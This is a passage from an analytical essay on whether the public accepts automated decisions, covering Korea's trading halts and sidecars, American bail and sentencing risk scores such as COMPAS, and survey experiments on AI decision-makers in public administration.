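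According to the headline of *4% 떨어진 건 일도 아냐” 밥 먹듯 사이드카* (문, 2026), the market had halted trading 15 times in its history by 29 July, nine of them that year, so there had been only six halts before 2026.

On 6 November the KOSPI reached the trigger three minutes after the market opened. Overnight, the S&P 500 had lost 4.4% on fears that the midterm elections would slow the building of AI data centers, but that fall was too small to halt trading in New York. Korea's index depends heavily on two memory-chip makers, Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, which fell by about 8% and 10%. At 9:48, after the halt had ended, the index was still down 7.8%, and there had been no second rush to sell so far.

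Most of the criticism has concerned a milder safeguard, the *sidecar*. If futures contracts on the KOSPI 200 index move by 5% and stay there for a minute, the exchange suspends computer-driven "program" trading in the direction of the move for five minutes. Other investors can carry on. The KOSPI had 49 sidecars by 23 September, compared with 26 in all of 2008, according to Im (2026), in *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?*

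Critics argue that orders pile up during the five-minute suspension and then flood in, and that investors hurry to trade before it starts, which is the magnet effect again. Lee (2026), in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*, reports that a sidecar failed to prevent a circuit breaker on both 28 and 29 July. Prices might have fallen faster without the sidecar, but these events gave investors no visible reason to believe in it. On 6 November the sidecar, the milder measure, was triggered at about 9:34, after the circuit breaker had ended.

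Another complaint is that people stop paying attention when halts are frequent. The columnist 서 (2026) warned in *잦아진 사이드카, '비상벨'의 신뢰를 되살릴 때다* that an alarm that goes off every other day becomes background noise. 성 (2026) reported in *7월 코스피, 사이드카·서킷브레이커 발동 안된 날 3일뿐"…한탄 쏟아진 '음의 달력'* that a post on a Korean forum drew attention in July by pointing out that the month had more days with a sidecar or a circuit breaker than days without one.

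The United States introduced sidecars in 1988 and scrapped them in 1999, after the SEC found that trading halts could make it harder for the market to find the right price. Hong Kong lets people keep trading a fast-moving stock for five minutes, but only within a set price range. According to 박 (2026), in *올해만 68번 울렸다"···30년 된 '사이드카' 무용론 확산*, the Korea Exchange has so far resisted abolishing the sidecar, which it says is meant to keep shocks in the futures market from spreading to shares.

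Ordinary investors seem to have been more upset about their losses than about the halts. On 15 October, when both of Korea's main markets halted, *하루에 수천만원씩 날아갔다”…코스피 8% 폭락에 개미들 '패닉'* (이, 2026) described people who had bought shares because of brokers' optimistic forecasts and no longer knew whether to sell. Shin Se-don, an economist quoted in the article, had little sympathy with the sudden concern, saying "no one said anything when the market was rising abnormally".

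South Korea's Financial Services Commission announced stricter rules for single-stock leveraged products, which multiply the daily gains and losses of one company's shares, in *Strengthened Investor Protection Measures to Take Effect from August 19* (2026). Investors must now complete a mock trading session before buying these products.

These products can make a fall worse. Suppose a fund has 100 million won of investors' money and promises twice the daily return on a stock, so it holds a position worth 200 million. If the stock drops 10%, the position shrinks to 180 million and the investors' money to 80 million. To restore the two-to-one ratio, the fund has to cut its position to 160 million, so it sells 20 million won's worth after the price has fallen. A circuit breaker can delay that sale but doesn't remove the need for it.

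The halts did not change. An 8% fall still triggered the November circuit breaker, which stopped trading for 20 minutes. On 23 November the exchange used a sidecar for the second session in a row, under the same 5% rule, with the KOSPI down to about 4,211, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026).

### What investors are accepting

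An investor can't ignore a trading halt the way a driver can ignore a speed limit, because the exchange doesn't carry out the order. Compliance therefore doesn't show that investors accept the halts. Whether people object when they can is a better sign, and few seem to have objected to the circuit breakers in the United States or South Korea, even though the SEC doubted the evidence that the American ones calm markets.

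One reason is probably that a halt does most people very little harm. The four American halts added up to an hour, and Korea's 11 to less than four hours over ten months. Each ended by itself, without anyone having to appeal. *Contestability* also matters much less than it does for a fine, because investors caught by a halt aren't accused of anything and have no record to clear, and a hearing would take longer than a 15-minute halt.

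It is also hard to accuse exchanges of halting trading to make money, because they collect no fines and earn less while the market is closed. The American system does depend on a private company, S&P Dow Jones Indices, to calculate the index that triggers halts, and in 2022 that calculation still had no fully independent backup. But the company isn't paid per halt, unlike traffic camera contractors who get a share of each ticket.

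The halt is also a very limited decision. It pauses trading but doesn't set a price, require anyone to buy or sell, or depend on whether a fall is justified. When it ends, investors can trade at whatever price they agree on. A machine that chose the right price for Samsung shares and made everyone trade at it would need a much stronger justification, even if it caused less delay.

A halt binds everyone but doesn't affect everyone equally. A closure may badly hurt someone who has to raise cash the same day, while a long-term saver never notices it. Large investors can often reduce their risk in other markets, but small investors may have to wait. These differences matter little in a 15-minute halt and much more in one that lasts a whole day, which is another reason China's second trigger was harder to defend than its first.

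The Korean sidecar is a partial exception to this tolerance. It is shorter than the circuit breaker and leaves ordinary investors free to trade, but has attracted more criticism. Critics mostly object that the exchange keeps interrupting trading without any visible benefit, rather than that it has no right to do so. If they are right, a machine's decisions can lose people's respect even when they are brief and impersonal, if the interruptions become routine and seem to achieve nothing.

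## Risk scores in American bail and sentencing

A risk score concerns one named person, unlike a trading halt. It estimates what that person will do and can help a judge decide whether to jail them. It has less formal power than a speed camera because judges choose how much weight to give it and are free to ignore it. Its acceptance therefore depends on judges as well as the public.

### From past cases to a score

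Officials tried to predict reoffending long before they had computers. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 21 facts about each of 3,000 men paroled in Illinois to see which were associated with not breaking parole. He proposed giving a man one point for each of those facts that applied to him. Most of today's tools refine that method.

Pennsylvania's sentencing tool is a good example because the state publishes how it works. According to Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument methodology*, the state's sentencing commission started with 131,055 people sentenced between 2004 and 2006, followed them for three years, and looked for facts in their records that were associated with reoffending. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) explains that the tool uses age, gender, prior convictions, the type of offense and any juvenile record. Each fact is worth more points the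 more closely it is associated with reconviction, so a defendant under 21 gets 5 points for age and one over 49 gets none. The points add up to a score from 0 to 18, which the commission divided into low, typical and high risk.

People make contestable choices at each step. The commission first set out to predict rearrest, then switched to reconviction after critics objected that arrests partly reflect whom the police stop. Reviewers from Carnegie Mellon University found the high-risk band inaccurate, so the commission raised the cutoff for that band. The reviewers also recommended removing gender as a factor, but the commission kept it.

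A risk score describes a group, so if 60% of past defendants with a given score reoffended, the score can't show whether the person now in court will reoffend. Even the groups are hard to separate. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) built their own predictor from Virginia's records. It explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending, though it did sort many defendants into groups with higher and lower rates.

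The scores spread anyway, because the alternative is a judge's hunch, often formed in a few minutes. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, reports that 12 American jurisdictions used pretrial scores at the turn of the century. By 2022, 11 states used them statewide, and so did 228 counties in other states within their own courts. Supporters could point to a 2018 simulation by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, in which an algorithm that decided whom to detain before trial cut crime by up to 24% without increasing the jail population. In real courts, however, judges make that decision.

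### The secret formula in State v. Loomis

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included an assessment from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool from a company then called Northpointe. COMPAS rates people from one to ten on their risk of pretrial misconduct, of any reoffending and of violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five of supervision.

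Loomis argued that the score violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure. He could not check its accuracy because Northpointe treated the formula as a trade secret. He also objected that the score was based on data about groups, although he was entitled to an individualized sentence, and that it took his gender into account.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three arguments. On secrecy, the justices answered that Loomis could check the formula's inputs. His report listed 21 questions and answers, including that he had 12 previous arrests, and he was free to argue that other facts made the score wrong. This only partly answers the objection, because a defendant who corrects 12 arrests to 10 still can't find out whether the correction matters. Secrecy also hampered the court, because neither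 side could prove how COMPAS used gender. Loomis thought it might count being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared men with other men. The justices decided that using gender made the scores more accurate either way.

The court agreed with Loomis that COMPAS describes groups rather than individuals. Wisconsin's corrections department had warned that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a record of failed supervision could score medium or high for violence without having committed a violent offense. The department expected its staff to disagree with the score in about 10% of cases, and the court expected judges to use the same discretion.

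So the court let judges consult COMPAS under restrictions. They may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision. They must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Every sentencing report with a COMPAS score must now warn the judge that the formula is secret, that the score identifies high-risk groups and not high-risk individuals, and that researchers in some studies have asked whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk. It must also state that nobody had yet validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population and that its makers intended it for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

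These restrictions are hard to apply. The court allowed judges to use the score as a factor in deciding whether someone can live safely under supervision, but not in deciding whether to imprison them, and these are often the same question. Loomis's judge had mentioned the score while ruling out probation. The justices upheld the sentence partly because that judge later said it would have been the same without COMPAS. Only the judge can know whether that is true, and if it is, the score had no effect on the sentence.

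The warnings also give a judge little to act on. A judge who reads that studies have "raised questions" about minority defendants can't tell whether to treat a score of eight as a six. The research cited in the opinion was mixed. New York had found COMPAS satisfactory. Reviewers in California could not recommend it in 2007, but a later study there found that its general scale met the conventional standard of 0.70, though its violence scale did not. At 0.70, a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender 70% of the time.

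Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) notes that the decision was unanimous and that the tool's developer admitted he had not designed it for sentencing. Loomis petitioned the US Supreme Court in October 2016, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*. The justices asked the federal government for its opinion and then, in June 2017, declined to hear the case.

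### Why both sides were right about COMPAS

Seven weeks before the Loomis decision, ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida, which found that the mistakes tended to hurt Black defendants and help white ones. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants low risk.

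Northpointe replied that a fair score should indicate the same likelihood of reoffending whatever the defendant's race, and that COMPAS scores nearly did. Among defendants rated medium or high risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended.

Both sets of figures were correct, and a formula published by the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova in 2017 shows how they fit together:

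False positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags as risky. It depends on three quantities: p, the share of the group that reoffends; the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who reoffend; and the false negative rate (FNR), the share of reoffenders whom the tool does not flag. There are p/(1 − p) reoffenders for every non-reoffender. The tool flags a share 1 − FNR of them, and it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every right one. Multiplying these three terms gives the number of wrong flags per non-reoffender, which is the false positive rate.

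Suppose the tool has the same PPV (0.6) and FNR (0.4) in two groups of 1,000 people, so in each group 60% of those it flags reoffend and it misses 40% of those who reoffend. In the first group, 500 people reoffend, and the tool catches 300 of them. It flags 500 people in all, so it wrongly flags 200 of the 500 who don't reoffend, a false positive rate of 40%. In the second group, 300 people reoffend, and the tool catches 180 of them. It flags 300 people in all, so it wrongly flags 120 of the 700 who don't reoffend, a false positive rate of about 17%.

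In the Broward County data, about 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended. Putting those rates into the formula with the other COMPAS figures gives false positive rates of 44% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, each within a percentage point of what ProPublica reported.

While the two groups reoffend at different rates, no adjustment to the tool removes the conflict, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly or flags nobody at all. If flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups (equal PPV) and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each (equal FNR), the false positive rates must differ, because the reoffending rate p, and so p/(1 − p), differs. An agency could force the false positive rates to match, but to lower the 40% rate to 17% without changing the PPV, it would have to flag so few people in that group that it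 caught 26% of the reoffenders there, against 60% in the other. In practice, raising the cutoff for one group changes both the PPV and the share of reoffenders the tool misses.

Which measure should be equal across races depends partly on whether one takes the judge's position or the defendant's. A judge needs to know how often flagged defendants reoffend, and would be misled if that rate varied by race. A defendant who would never have reoffended cares about the chance of being wrongly flagged, which in Broward County was nearly twice as high for Black defendants. Northpointe's standard seems better for a tool meant to inform judges, because equalizing false positive rates would require different cutoffs by race, and two people with the same estimated risk could then receive different labels.

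But Northpointe's standard relies on data that count people as reoffending only if the police catch them. If the police are more likely to catch Black offenders than white ones, the true rates are closer together than the recorded ones, and a flag that seems to indicate the same risk for both groups doesn't. Pennsylvania's switch from rearrest to reconviction reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a conviction also starts with an arrest.

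The formula applies to any yes-or-no prediction, so a judge who sorts defendants by instinct faces the same conflict. But nobody can measure it without a record of the predictions. A computed score leaves such a record, which is probably one reason the argument about fairness began over software. The formula also makes it hard for legislators to write a law against bias. Under an Idaho bill described in Mapping Pretrial Injustice's *State Laws on RATs* (risk assessment tools), courts could use a pretrial algorithm only after someone had shown it to be free of bias against any legally protected class. ProPublica and Northpointe could have examined the same tool and disagreed about whether it met that standard.

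The harm from a false positive also depends on what the flag leads to. A text message reminding defendants of their court date does them almost no harm, but being jailed can make them lose a job or a home.

### Virginia's judges and young defendants

Virginia began giving judges risk scores in the early 2000s. For nonviolent offenders, a low score came with a recommendation to keep the person out of jail or prison. For sex offenders, a high score raised the top of the recommended sentencing range. Judges could disregard both recommendations.

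To test whether the scores influenced judges, Stevenson and Doleac compared people whose scores fell just on either side of a cutoff, who were almost alike except for the recommendation. Nonviolent offenders who barely qualified for leniency were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who barely missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Sex offenders just above their cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to be locked up than those just below it, and their sentences were 34% longer. The scores did influence judges, but fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative to jail or prison received one.

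The economists then compared defendants who were eligible for scoring with those who weren't, before and after scoring began. Among nonviolent offenders, total incarceration did not change, but judges shifted it from people with low scores to people with high ones. That shift should have reduced crime if the scores gave judges new information, but the economists found no robust evidence that it did. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

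Age explains part of this. Young people reoffend more, so a low age raises the score, but judges have traditionally been more lenient with young defendants because they consider them less to blame. After the scores were introduced, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and their sentences grew by 12%. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, the increases were 15 points and 53%. The published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), concludes that strictly following the recommendations would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young.

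A judge may agree that a 19-year-old with a high risk score is likely to reoffend and still spare the defendant prison because it seems undeserved. On Raz's account, a good enough score could have authority over the prediction but not over the sentence, because the judge's reasons for a sentence include blame and mercy, which the score leaves out.

Judges' discretion did less good elsewhere. Stevenson and Doleac found no statewide effect on racial disparities, though their estimates can't exclude a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences. But disparities grew in the courts where judges responded most to the scores. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges there also sentenced them more harshly than white defendants with the same score. A study of bail in Kentucky that Pruss summarizes similarly found that judges overrode recommendations of leniency more often for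 Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

The sex-offender scores could only authorize longer sentences, yet sentences fell overall. One possible reason is that releasing someone who commits another crime can end a judge's career, while locking up someone harmless attracts no notice. A low score gives the judge a defense if an offender given a lenient sentence commits another crime. Stevenson and Doleac tentatively propose this explanation, which they call the "Willie Horton hypothesis" after an offender who featured in political attack advertisements in the 1980s. If they are right, judges valued the score partly as protection from public blame.

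### Pennsylvania's unused tool

In 2010, Pennsylvania's legislature ordered its sentencing commission to produce a risk score, and the tool took effect ten years later. Before then, the commission received more than 100 public submissions, nearly all hostile. Civil-liberties groups called the tool racist, and probation officers expected it to add to their work. Staff told Pruss that the law required them to go ahead anyway, so they removed the most controversial parts one at a time.

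In the final version, judges never see the score. If the defendant's risk is low or high, a small box on the sentencing form reads "Additional Information", to suggest that the judge order a background report. Otherwise the box reads "NA". The commission hoped the reports would help judges identify people who could safely receive a sentence other than prison.

Pruss interviewed 15 judges in five counties, along with probation officers and commission staff. Only two judges consulted the tool regularly, and neither could remember it changing a decision. Five called it useless or worthless. Several asked where on the form it was, and one didn't believe the county had such a tool and phoned a supervisor during the interview. The commission's own figures showed no change in how often judges ordered reports. Pruss contacted 86 judges to get these 15, and discloses having taken part in activism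 against such technology. But the judges who agreed to talk were probably more interested in risk scores than most, so their neglect of this tool is stronger evidence that judges ignored it.

Judges ignored this tool mainly because they had no use for its advice. Each judge already had a settled habit of ordering background reports or not ordering them, and in Philadelphia and Pittsburgh the reports contained little that a judge couldn't learn by asking the defendant. A report could also take 60 days or more, and a low-risk defendant might spend that time in jail. Some judges also distrusted algorithms. One told Pruss they had been "elected to be a judge, not a robot", and about half worried that a formula would hide a defendant's humanity. Yet a small majority supported risk scores at some stage of a case, and many wanted more data than they were getting.

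Through public consultation, critics therefore got rid of the features they feared most, but those were also the features a judge might have used. The rest of the tool remained because of the legislature's order, and the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing still lists it as in effect. If its opponents now leave it alone, that is because it does too little to be worth fighting, not because they have come to accept it.

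### Judges who pick and choose

Pennsylvania seems to be an extreme case. In a national survey cited by Esthappan, 63% of judges said they always or often agreed with pretrial scores, and 79% said their decisions were always or often consistent with the recommendations. These answers are self-reported, and a judge can agree with a score without being influenced by it.

Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts between July 2022 and July 2023, 44% of those who handled pretrial hearings there. He also interviewed prosecutors, public defenders and pretrial officers. Hearings most often lasted about five minutes, and the judges had too many cases for the time available. They had a legal duty to protect the public while imposing the least restrictive conditions, and the public would blame them for a bad release. They dealt with these pressures by invoking risk scores selectively,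 to justify punitive decisions. In Virginia, by contrast, low scores may have protected judges from blame for lenient ones.

An experiment with 340 judges suggests that a score can also change how a judge sees the other facts of a case. In *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants* (2020), researchers gave each judge one of four versions of the same case and asked for a sentence of probation, jail or prison. The defendant was either relatively poor or relatively affluent, and the file either included risk assessment information or didn't. When it was included, judges were less likely to lock up the affluent defendant and more likely to lock up the poor one.

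The researchers suggest that poverty can make defendants seem less to blame for their crime but also more likely to commit another. Risk information may have led judges to think about future crime instead of past blame, and so to treat poverty as a reason for jail rather than mercy. The researchers had not predicted this result, and it comes from one hypothetical case, so it needs to be replicated. It did remain after they accounted for the judge's sex, race, politics and jurisdiction.

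The Wisconsin court relied on judges' discretion to correct for COMPAS's errors. Judges do depart from risk scores, but not always in ways the court would have wanted. In Virginia, they were more lenient with young defendants, but in some courts they also treated Black defendants more harshly than others with the same scores. A defendant who knows that a human makes the final decision knows who is responsible for it, which matters for an appeal, but can't infer much about whether the decision will be fairer.

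### California votes on cash bail

In 2018 California passed a law to end cash bail, under which defendants pay to get out of jail before trial. Local officials would instead rate each defendant's risk, release low-risk defendants, and hold high-risk ones for a judge, who could order them detained without bail. Bail companies, which guarantee a defendant's bail for a fee, stood to lose their business in the state and collected enough signatures to force a referendum. In November 2020, 56% of voters rejected the law in that referendum, Proposition 25, so it never took effect.

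The industry created the vote and paid for much of the opposition, so the result is hard to read as a public rejection of algorithms. But the supporters had more money and the backing of the governor and the state Democratic Party, so it doesn't prove that an industry can buy a result either.

Many people outside the bail industry also distrusted the scores. In July 2018, more than 100 civil-rights and community groups signed a statement against pretrial risk assessment. In February 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute, for years one of the tools' main promoters, withdrew its support over racial bias. Human Rights Watch wanted to end cash bail but still opposed Proposition 25. The industry then adopted the argument, and the official case against the measure included a warning to voters about discriminatory profiling by computer. Many Californians probably first heard this objection from people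 who sold bail bonds, but that doesn't mean those who came to share it were insincere.

The ballot question combined abolishing cash bail, requiring risk scores and widening judges' power to detain people, so the result can't show how many voters objected to the scores. But objections to the scores were a major reason the measure lost the support of part of the civil-rights movement, and that loss probably hurt it in a heavily Democratic state.

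Judges in many California counties continued to use risk scores when setting cash bail, which voters had chosen to keep. This continued use is more informative than the vote. Under a separate law, agencies that use a pretrial tool must validate it at least once every three years, and the Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release* describes annual reports on outcomes and possible bias. The bail industry had little reason to fight a score that didn't threaten its business. Most voters have probably never heard that the scores are still used, so the lack of public opposition since 2020 looks more like acquiescence than acceptance.

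New Jersey adopted much the same combination by putting only part of it to voters. In 2014, 62% of them approved a constitutional amendment that let judges deny bail to dangerous defendants but did not mention an algorithm. The legislature had put the risk scores in an accompanying law, which took effect in 2017 and nearly ended cash bail.

### A tool for release becomes a tool for detention

Risk scores are still widely used. In *2026 Criminal Justice and Civil Liberties*, a presentation to Hawaii's legislature, Petis (2026) counts 23 other states whose bail laws provide for pretrial risk assessment. Stevenson and Doleac (2023), in *Online Appendix*, list Alabama, Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon among the states that use risk scores in sentencing. A federal order of December 2025 opposes state regulation of AI, but Bains, Chohlas-Wood and Kinsey (2026), in *States can—and should—regulate AI in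 criminal justice*, say states can still decide how their own courts use AI because the order exempts laws on a state government's own purchase and use of it.

The politics around risk scores have changed more than the scores themselves. In the 2010s reformers promoted them as a way to release people who were in jail only because they were poor. Political opinion has since turned against release. In August 2025 President Trump ordered officials to identify places that had largely ended cash bail, as a step toward withholding federal money from them. That autumn Texas amended its constitution to let judges deny bail for more violent and sexual offenses. After a man released without bail killed a woman on public transport in Charlotte, North Carolina told judges to consider dangerous behavior and mental health history. *States Rapidly Advancing Wide-Ranging Bail Reform* (2026), from ALEC, a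 conservative group that drafts model laws, lists risk assessment among the more modest ways to tighten bail.

From 1 January 2027, Oklahoma courts must consider a validated risk assessment when they set conditions of release. The bill's House sponsor said this would stop "dangerous criminals from slipping through the cracks" (Oklahoma House of Representatives, *Public Protection Act Signed into Law*, 2026). The duty applies only in judicial districts that have a pretrial release program (Baggett, *The 2026 Oklahoma Legislative Update*, 2026). Whether a risk score favors release or detention depends on where officials set the cutoffs and what they do with the people above them, so a state can adopt the tool its opponents wanted and use it for the opposite purpose.

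Right on Crime's *Oklahoma Advances Risk-Based Pretrial Decisions with Senate Bill 1618* cites a survey in which 78% of the state's voters supported using risk assessments to help determine who stays in jail before trial. Both the group and the survey's sponsor, the conservative conference CPAC, favor such policies. The survey question also presented the score as only an aid to judges, with nothing given up in return, whereas Californians had to give up cash bail to get risk scores. As with traffic cameras, people seem to like the general idea more than a particular law.

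Advocates across this debate now mostly agree that decisions should not be based on a score alone. R Street Institute's *10 Practical Ways to Improve State Bail Systems* (2026) recommends that every court use a validated score at the earliest bail decision, that officials keep rechecking its accuracy, and that no one be detained because of a score alone.

According to ALEC, Oklahoma's bill went further by requiring courts to document any departure from the assessment. Stevenson and Doleac had argued that risk scores will rarely bring about reform unless judges face some consequence for deviating from them. Documentation is a minor one, and it will probably weigh more on judges who release high-risk defendants than on those who jail low-risk ones. If a released defendant commits a crime, a reporter can find the judge's written disagreement with the score. Judges must also document a decision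 to jail a low-risk defendant, but nobody will ever learn whether that person would have stayed out of trouble.

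## Survey experiments on AI making public decisions

American courts leave the final decision to a judge, so the history of risk scores can't show how people would react if a machine set bail alone. Researchers have tried to find out by describing an imaginary public decision to hundreds or thousands of people, varying who or what makes it, and asking how fair it seems.

### How the experiments work

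In a *vignette experiment*, each participant reads a short story and then rates it. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) told 5,086 Americans about a 25-year-old man whom police had caught with four pounds of marijuana in his car. Some read that an experienced judge had refused him bail, and others read that an algorithm had. Everyone then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. Participants were assigned to the versions at random, so the difference in average ratings measures the effect of replacing the judge with an algorithm. The algorithm scored 0.58 points lower, a difference the researchers call the *human-AI fairness gap*.

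The gap is well established but small. The type of decision-maker and whether Smith received a hearing together explained only about 3% of the variation in ratings. People who read the same story often gave ratings that differed by much more than half a point.

Participants who rate Smith's case don't risk jail themselves, and they can't appeal or vote the system out. Their ratings therefore measure something close to perceived legitimacy, but are much weaker evidence of acceptance, which also depends on what people do. Average ratings also don't show how strongly people feel. In 2025 most Ontario drivers told pollsters that they supported cameras near schools, but vandals still cut cameras down. Participants also know that software made the decision, and researchers often assure them that it is accurate. Many people subject to real systems don't know that software is involved. The experiments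 are better for comparing designs than for predicting whether the public would tolerate any of them.

Survey experiments on AI making public decisions are also rarer than the volume of research on AI attitudes suggests. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 publications from 2011 to 2025. About one in eight was a survey experiment, and 21 concerned public administration. More than a quarter covered the United States, the most studied country, followed by Germany and Britain.

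### How much human involvement people want

In April 2019, Starke and Lünich asked 572 people in Germany to judge how the European Union divides its annual budget (*Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*). Everyone saw the same pie chart of spending, but the text attributed the budget to politicians, to an AI system, or to politicians acting on an AI system's proposals.

Participants rated the AI system acting alone below the politicians on every measure. On five-point scales, it scored about half a point lower for citizens' influence and 0.2 to 0.35 points lower for the fairness of the process, the budget's chance of achieving its goals and participants' own acceptance of it. The spending was identical in every version, so participants gave lower ratings because a machine had drawn up the budget.

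When politicians kept the final decision, most of this penalty disappeared. Participants rated the process and the budget about as highly as when politicians worked without AI. They rated only citizens' influence lower, by 0.26 points, and that rating was already low for politicians working without AI, averaging 1.9 out of 5. The participants were unpaid volunteers, and 59% had higher education, so they don't represent the German population well.

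A larger and more representative sample later gave similar answers about a more local question. In the summer of 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had disrupted gas supplies, Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis?*, asked 1,205 Germans about choosing sites for wind turbines. A council of citizens proposed the sites in one version, and an AI system did in the other, using data that included how far local people accepted turbines. A regional authority gave final approval in both.

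Participants rated the AI version 0.23 points lower for citizens' influence, but showed no detectable difference in their ratings of the process's fairness, its expected success or their approval of the decision. Quoting a minister who called energy a weapon didn't make people more willing to use AI. German planning rarely involves a citizens' council, so the human version was unusually democratic, and AI might have scored better against an ordinary planning office. Still, participants may have felt that residents have less influence when a system analyzes their opinions as data than when they can join a council.

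In a survey that Lünich and colleagues cite, only about 15% of Germans favored using AI in political decisions. The general question probably makes people think of a machine that governs alone, while the wind-farm story described a limited task with an official in charge. Similarly, people judged a well-run traffic camera program that was described to them more favorably than the one their own city ran.

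Hermstrüwer and Langenbach varied how much work the human did, which neither German experiment did. They recruited 1,598 Americans online, and each rated one of four procedures for deciding where police should patrol, which pupils a school should admit and where refugees should live.

| Who decides | Average fairness (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| An official who always analyzes the case and also sees the software's assessment | 5.20 |
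| An official working without software | 4.89 |
| An official who usually relies on the software alone | 4.84 |
| Software, with no human able to override it | 4.64 |

Participants liked the combination of a diligent official and software partly because they expected it to be the most accurate. But expected accuracy doesn't explain why software alone came last, because they thought it was about as accurate as an official without software.

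The official who usually relies on the software scored almost the same as the one who works without it, and the difference was not statistically significant. An agency could therefore automate nearly everything, keep a person to sign off, and lose little perceived legitimacy, even if that person never caught a mistake. The participants were told honestly how little the official did, but a real agency would be tempted to exaggerate the official's diligence.

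### Hearings and reasons

In Chen and colleagues' stories, Smith sometimes received a hearing before the decision. When an algorithm was in charge, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words so that the algorithm could assess his credibility and emotions. Hearings raised fairness ratings by about 0.29 points overall, and the researchers detected no difference in this effect between judges and algorithms. Fairness ratings rose by about as much when anyone could retrace the decision with a flowchart.

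The researchers conclude that courts could close the gap through "algorithmic offsetting", which means using AI judges to give people hearings and clear decisions they would not have received from human judges. In their data, if the two effects add up, an algorithm needed both a hearing and an understandable decision to score about 4.4, the same as a human judge who provided neither. A human judge who provided both scored about 5.1.

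So offsetting works only where people would otherwise get neither a hearing nor a decision they can follow. Many real proceedings provide neither, and the researchers point out that AI hearings may be cheap enough to offer widely. A litigant whose small claim would otherwise be decided on paper might reasonably prefer an AI hearing, but that reason to switch doesn't apply to a defendant who already gets a proper hearing from a judge.

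Participants also rated how accurate and thorough the decision-maker was, how well it understood Smith's perspective, and whether he would feel he had been able to make his case. The researchers used these ratings to estimate why the algorithm seemed less fair. Doubts about its accuracy accounted for about 29% of the gap, doubts about whether it had considered all the facts for 27%, and the feeling that Smith had no voice for only 2%. This suggests that people might come to accept AI judges as they become more accurate, although the story had already described the algorithm as highly accurate and participants apparently didn't fully believe it. The estimates also assume that nothing else influenced both participants' doubts and their fairness ratings, which can't be tested.

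This seems to contradict Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's finding that accuracy explained almost none of the dislike of software acting alone. One possible reason is that everyone who read about Smith knew he had lost, which could lead them to suspect a mistake, whereas Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants rated procedures without knowing how any case had ended.

Giving the reason for a particular decision may help more when a machine made the decision than when a person did. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) showed 4,250 Germans official replies to an asylum seeker who wanted to move closer to his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place and a graduate applying for a master's program. Some replies carried an official's signature, while others stated that the decision was fully automated.

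The replies also differed in how they explained the decision. Some refusals gave the mother no reason, some only cited the "applicable regulations", and some stated the criteria in general terms. Others added a detail about her own case, either that the daycare centers she had chosen were full or that she could have had a place if she had considered centers further away.

Without a reason specific to the case, the automated replies scored at least 0.47 points lower than the signed ones on a seven-point scale. With such a reason, the gap shrank to about 0.2 points. The gap nearly disappeared for the master's program but stayed around 0.3 for daycare.

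Agencies should probably care more about how automated letters that give the specific cause of a decision compare with signed letters that don't. The researchers estimated that the automated letters scored about 0.6 points higher than signed letters that gave no reason, and about 0.2 points higher than signed letters that cited the regulations. People who now receive form letters from an overworked office might therefore think an automated system fairer if its letters gave the specific cause.

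But the words "applicable regulations" also raised ratings, by about 0.4 points for signed letters and 0.3 for automated ones, although they explain nothing. An explanation can make a decision seem fairer without helping anyone challenge it. An agency that judged its letters only by how fair they seemed to people would have some incentive to reassure readers instead of giving them useful information.

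In Chen and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, clarity helped judges and algorithms about equally. The results may differ because the American participants learned only that someone could work out the reasoning, while the German participants read the reason itself. The mother could also phone the daycare centers to check whether they were full. If they were, there had been little to decide, so it mattered less who made the decision.

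### Stakes and discretion

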